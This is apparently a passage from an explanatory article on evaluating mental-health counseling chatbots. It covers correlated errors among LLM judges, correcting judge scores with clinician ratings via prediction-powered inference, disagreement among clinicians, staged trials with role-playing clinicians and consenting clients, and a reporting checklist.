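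Different companies train their judges on overlapping text, and then on similar feedback about which replies people prefer. That feedback probably favors warm and well-organized replies. Every judge also sees only the transcript, so if Marta agreed to the homework just to end the session, no judge can detect that unless her messages show it.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

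The number of effective votes is the number of fully independent judges that would be as informative as the panel. For *k* judges, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

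All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Its majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of all pairs, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8 percent). Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

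Using judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective votes fell to 1.93. Changing the judge's family can still expose a preference for text from related models, but it does much less to remove errors that most models share.

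Ambiguity may explain some of these shared errors, but it can't be the main explanation. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a judge that chooses the second is hardly wrong. Even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, though, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 when the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task closer to scoring a counselor.

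Nobody has measured effective votes for judges of whole counseling sessions. If the correlation were also 0.39, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. The developer needs human scores for some of the sessions to find out, because agreement between judges doesn't show which of their shared opinions are wrong.

### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agreement. Three people and five models scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, on questions about health, money and everyday life. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

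| Quality | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Freedom from invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

For the last two qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A developer who saw only the judges' scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

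Averaging scores from more judges improved agreement with human ratings, but only to a limited extent. Mukherjee and colleagues used the average of two people's scores as the standard and expressed agreement as an angle, which converts to a correlation through $r=\cos\theta$. For acceptable language, the correlation was about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for the average of five. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives 0.40, below the 0.43 that a third person reached.

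Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match a person on the last two qualities. Their estimates support this, but the shortfall is small, and for invented facts only about 0.01. A large panel of judges could therefore be almost as good as one human rater. It would still be worse than several, because averaging people's scores also makes them more reliable.

The study's results on health questions in three languages are more worrying for anyone who relies on cross-model checks. Judges rated answers from their own family no differently than other judges did, so a test for family preference would have found nothing wrong. But the average correlation between a judge's scores and the human ratings was only 0.09. The human ratings may have been unreliable too, because they came from a pool of 15 people and the researchers couldn't measure from the data how well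 those people agreed.

### Judges can favor models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that make similar mistakes, even if a different company developed them. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

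$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for whether they give the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

Nine judge models marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is only a correlation, but there is an obvious mechanism. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking will mark that answer as right. Similarly, a judge that rates quick reassurance as helpful for anxious clients will give higher marks to any counselor chatbot trained to offer it, whichever company built it.

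Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, today's judges may be less independent than older ones. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Human ratings can correct a judge's average error even if nobody knows what causes it. The judge scores every session, clinicians score a random selection, and the developer adds the average difference to the judge's overall mean. This is the simplest use of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. The corrected mean is

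$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)$$

where *f* is the judge's score, *h* is the clinicians' score, *N* is the number of sessions and *n* is the number that clinicians also scored.

Suppose the judge's mean over 600 sessions is 4.9. Clinicians score 60 of these sessions, chosen at random, and their scores are on average 0.5 lower than the judge's. The corrected mean is 4.9 − 0.5 = 4.4. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the differences have one of 0.7, the standard error is

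$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7^2}{60}+\frac{0.5^2}{600}}\approx0.09$$

The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore about 4.2 to 4.6. (The formula treats the two samples as separate. Because the 60 sessions are among the 600, the standard error could differ slightly, but by less than 0.01.)

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 60 human ratings. Running 6,000 simulated sessions instead of 600 would reduce the standard error only from 0.093 to 0.091. Without the correction, the interval would be much narrower, 4.86 to 4.94, but it would exclude the clinicians' likely average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that when judges were substantially biased, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about as often as they should.

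The developer usually cares more about its chatbot's lead over a rival. Suppose the rival talks to the same 600 clients and the judge gives it a mean of 4.6, which is 0.3 below the developer's chatbot. Clinicians then score the rival's sessions with the same 60 clients, and their mean is 0.3 lower than the judge's. The corrected means are 4.4 for the developer's chatbot and 4.3 for the rival, so the lead shrinks to 0.1.

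The corrected lead is also less certain than either mean. For each client, the developer subtracts the lead in the judge's scores from the lead in the clinicians' ratings. If the standard deviation is 0.9 for these differences and 0.6 for the judge's leads, the 95 percent interval for the corrected lead is −0.13 to 0.33. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true lead of 0.2 would require ratings for about 180 clients, or 360 sessions. That is expensive, but the correction also removes any average same-family lift from the judge, whereas switching to another judge can at most help detect it.

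### How good the judge has to be

A judge saves human work only if its scores rise and fall with the clinicians' scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human ratings the combination is worth:

$$n_{\text{worth}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge and the human raters. The formula applies to a refined version of the correction, which gives a weak judge less influence. In the example, $\rho$ would be 0.5 if the clinicians' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The 60 human ratings and 600 judge scores would then give the same precision as about 77 human ratings alone, so the judge would have replaced only 17 human ratings. If $\rho^2$ were 0.6 instead of 0.25, they would give the same precision as 130.

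Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and says that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. A low $\rho^2$ can also come from noisy ratings, because no judge can closely predict ratings that are mostly noise.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with biased judges and ratings on a scale, tests on uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect." This can happen because a judge with little random error gives precise results, so even a small bias toward one chatbot can produce a statistically significant difference.

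The method also has some practical requirements:

- **The sessions must be a random selection.** If clinicians score only the sessions that the judge flagged as dangerous, the average difference won't apply to the rest.
- **The judge must be finished first.** A developer who adjusts the judge's prompt to match the 60 human scores will underestimate its errors on the other 540. Any adjustment needs a separate set of rated sessions.
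- **Each chatbot needs enough ratings.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 per chatbot, and the accompanying software refuses to calculate a correction with fewer than 15.
- **Comparisons need matching clients.** Clinicians should score both chatbots' sessions with the same clients.

Scoring 60 sessions with one clinician each gives a better estimate of the average score than scoring 20 sessions with three clinicians each. Some sessions still need ratings from two or more clinicians so the developer can measure how well they agree.

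### What the correction leaves in place

The corrected score still comes from sessions with simulated clients. If Marta gives in too easily, clinicians can rate the counselor's replies with perfect accuracy and still never see how it would have handled someone more stubborn. Changing which model plays Marta in a crossed design can show whether the result depends on that model, but not whether all the models play her wrongly.

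The correction also treats the clinicians' scores as the truth, but clinicians disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to mental health messages on eight qualities. Their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30, and it was lowest on replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists based their ratings on different ideas of good care, such as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged or paying attention to the person's culture.

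By contrast, Bentley and colleagues found agreement of 0.77 among trained clinicians using a form about specific behaviors. The two studies used different statistics and materials, so comparing them doesn't show how much the form helped. Training and a detailed form are still sensible, though they can hide a real disagreement by having everyone apply the same view.

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging such ratings because the average may not match anyone's idea of good care. Averaging also makes the result look too certain. If clinicians' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of three clinicians has a standard error of 0.29 from the choice of clinicians alone, about three times the 0.09 in the example. A clinician's strictness has less effect on one chatbot's lead over another, but a clinician who puts safety first may prefer a different chatbot from one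 who values engagement. The developer should therefore report the lead in each clinician's ratings as well as the average lead.

### Clinicians in role, then consenting clients

The next step is to have clinicians play the clients. A clinician receives Marta's profile and talks to both counselor models without knowing which is which, and different clinicians score the transcripts. If the lead is 0.3 with simulated clients but close to zero when clinicians play the same profiles, the simulated clients probably created most of it. With only 50 profiles, only a large change in the lead will be clear.

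Clinicians playing the client can also do things that the simulated client's rules don't allow. They can mention suicidal thoughts just as the session is ending, or misunderstand an exercise the way their own clients do. Afterwards, they can say which reply made them want to stop talking, which someone reading the transcript might miss. But they know what a counselor is trying to achieve and may help the chatbot achieve it, and they aren't actually distressed.

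Sessions with real clients should come only after the chatbot has passed these tests. The clients need to give informed consent, and a clinician has to be able to intervene. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of group therapy with a chatbot, therapists could monitor the exchanges, and any mention of self-harm or abuse called for immediate human follow-up. As an indication of the workload, eight percent of participants in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours but did not need to contact anyone.

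Sessions with real clients include people who lose interest, misread a reply or feel worse the next day, which no simulation can provide. But these sessions can't rule out rare harms. If none of 100 clients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

A study needs a comparison group to show that the chatbot helps, because people often seek help when they feel worst and many would improve anyway. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) describes a trial in which clients who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. This is evidence that Therabot helped, but a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether an ordinary chatbot would have done as well.

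Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a more informative design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only completed the assessments. Comparing the first two groups tests whether the therapy design adds anything to a general chatbot. *Safety and User Experience* describes a narrower comparison, in which 160 people used one of two versions of the Woebot chatbot for two weeks, one with generative AI features and one that followed fixed rules. The trial could therefore isolate the effect of those features. A developer with two close versions of a counselor could copy this design, but would need far more people to detect a small difference.

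### What to report

Arawjo's checklist for publishing results covers the judge and the human ratings. The list below adds the simulated client, the training data and the model swaps. Its example entries are invented and continue the comparison between the developer's chatbot and the rival.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, prompt and settings for the data writer, filter, base model, client and judge | A full list, with the dates of all runs |
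| Family links | Every family that appears in more than one role, and any known training on another model's output | The data writer, client and judge are all from family A |
| Sessions | Number and source of profiles, length, and runs per profile | 600 profiles from published cases, 15 turns, one run each |
| Original result | The lead with its interval | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) |
| Judge swap | Which model replaced the judge, and the new lead | Family C, all 600 profiles: 0.22 (0.17 to 0.27) |
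| Client swap | Which model replaced the client, and the new lead | Family C, 150 profiles: 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) |
| Human sample | Who rated, how many sessions, how the developer chose them, and whether raters knew which chatbot they were reading | Six outside clinicians, both chatbots' sessions with 60 randomly chosen clients, names removed |
| Agreement | Clinicians with one another, and the judge with clinicians | 0.45 and 0.50 |
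| Corrected result | The lead after the human correction, and the lead according to each clinician | 0.10 (−0.13 to 0.33); four clinicians preferred the developer's chatbot and two the rival |
| Not tested | Roles not swapped, clients left out, and outcomes not measured | No retraining on another family's dialogues, no clients under 18, no real clients, no symptoms measured afterwards |
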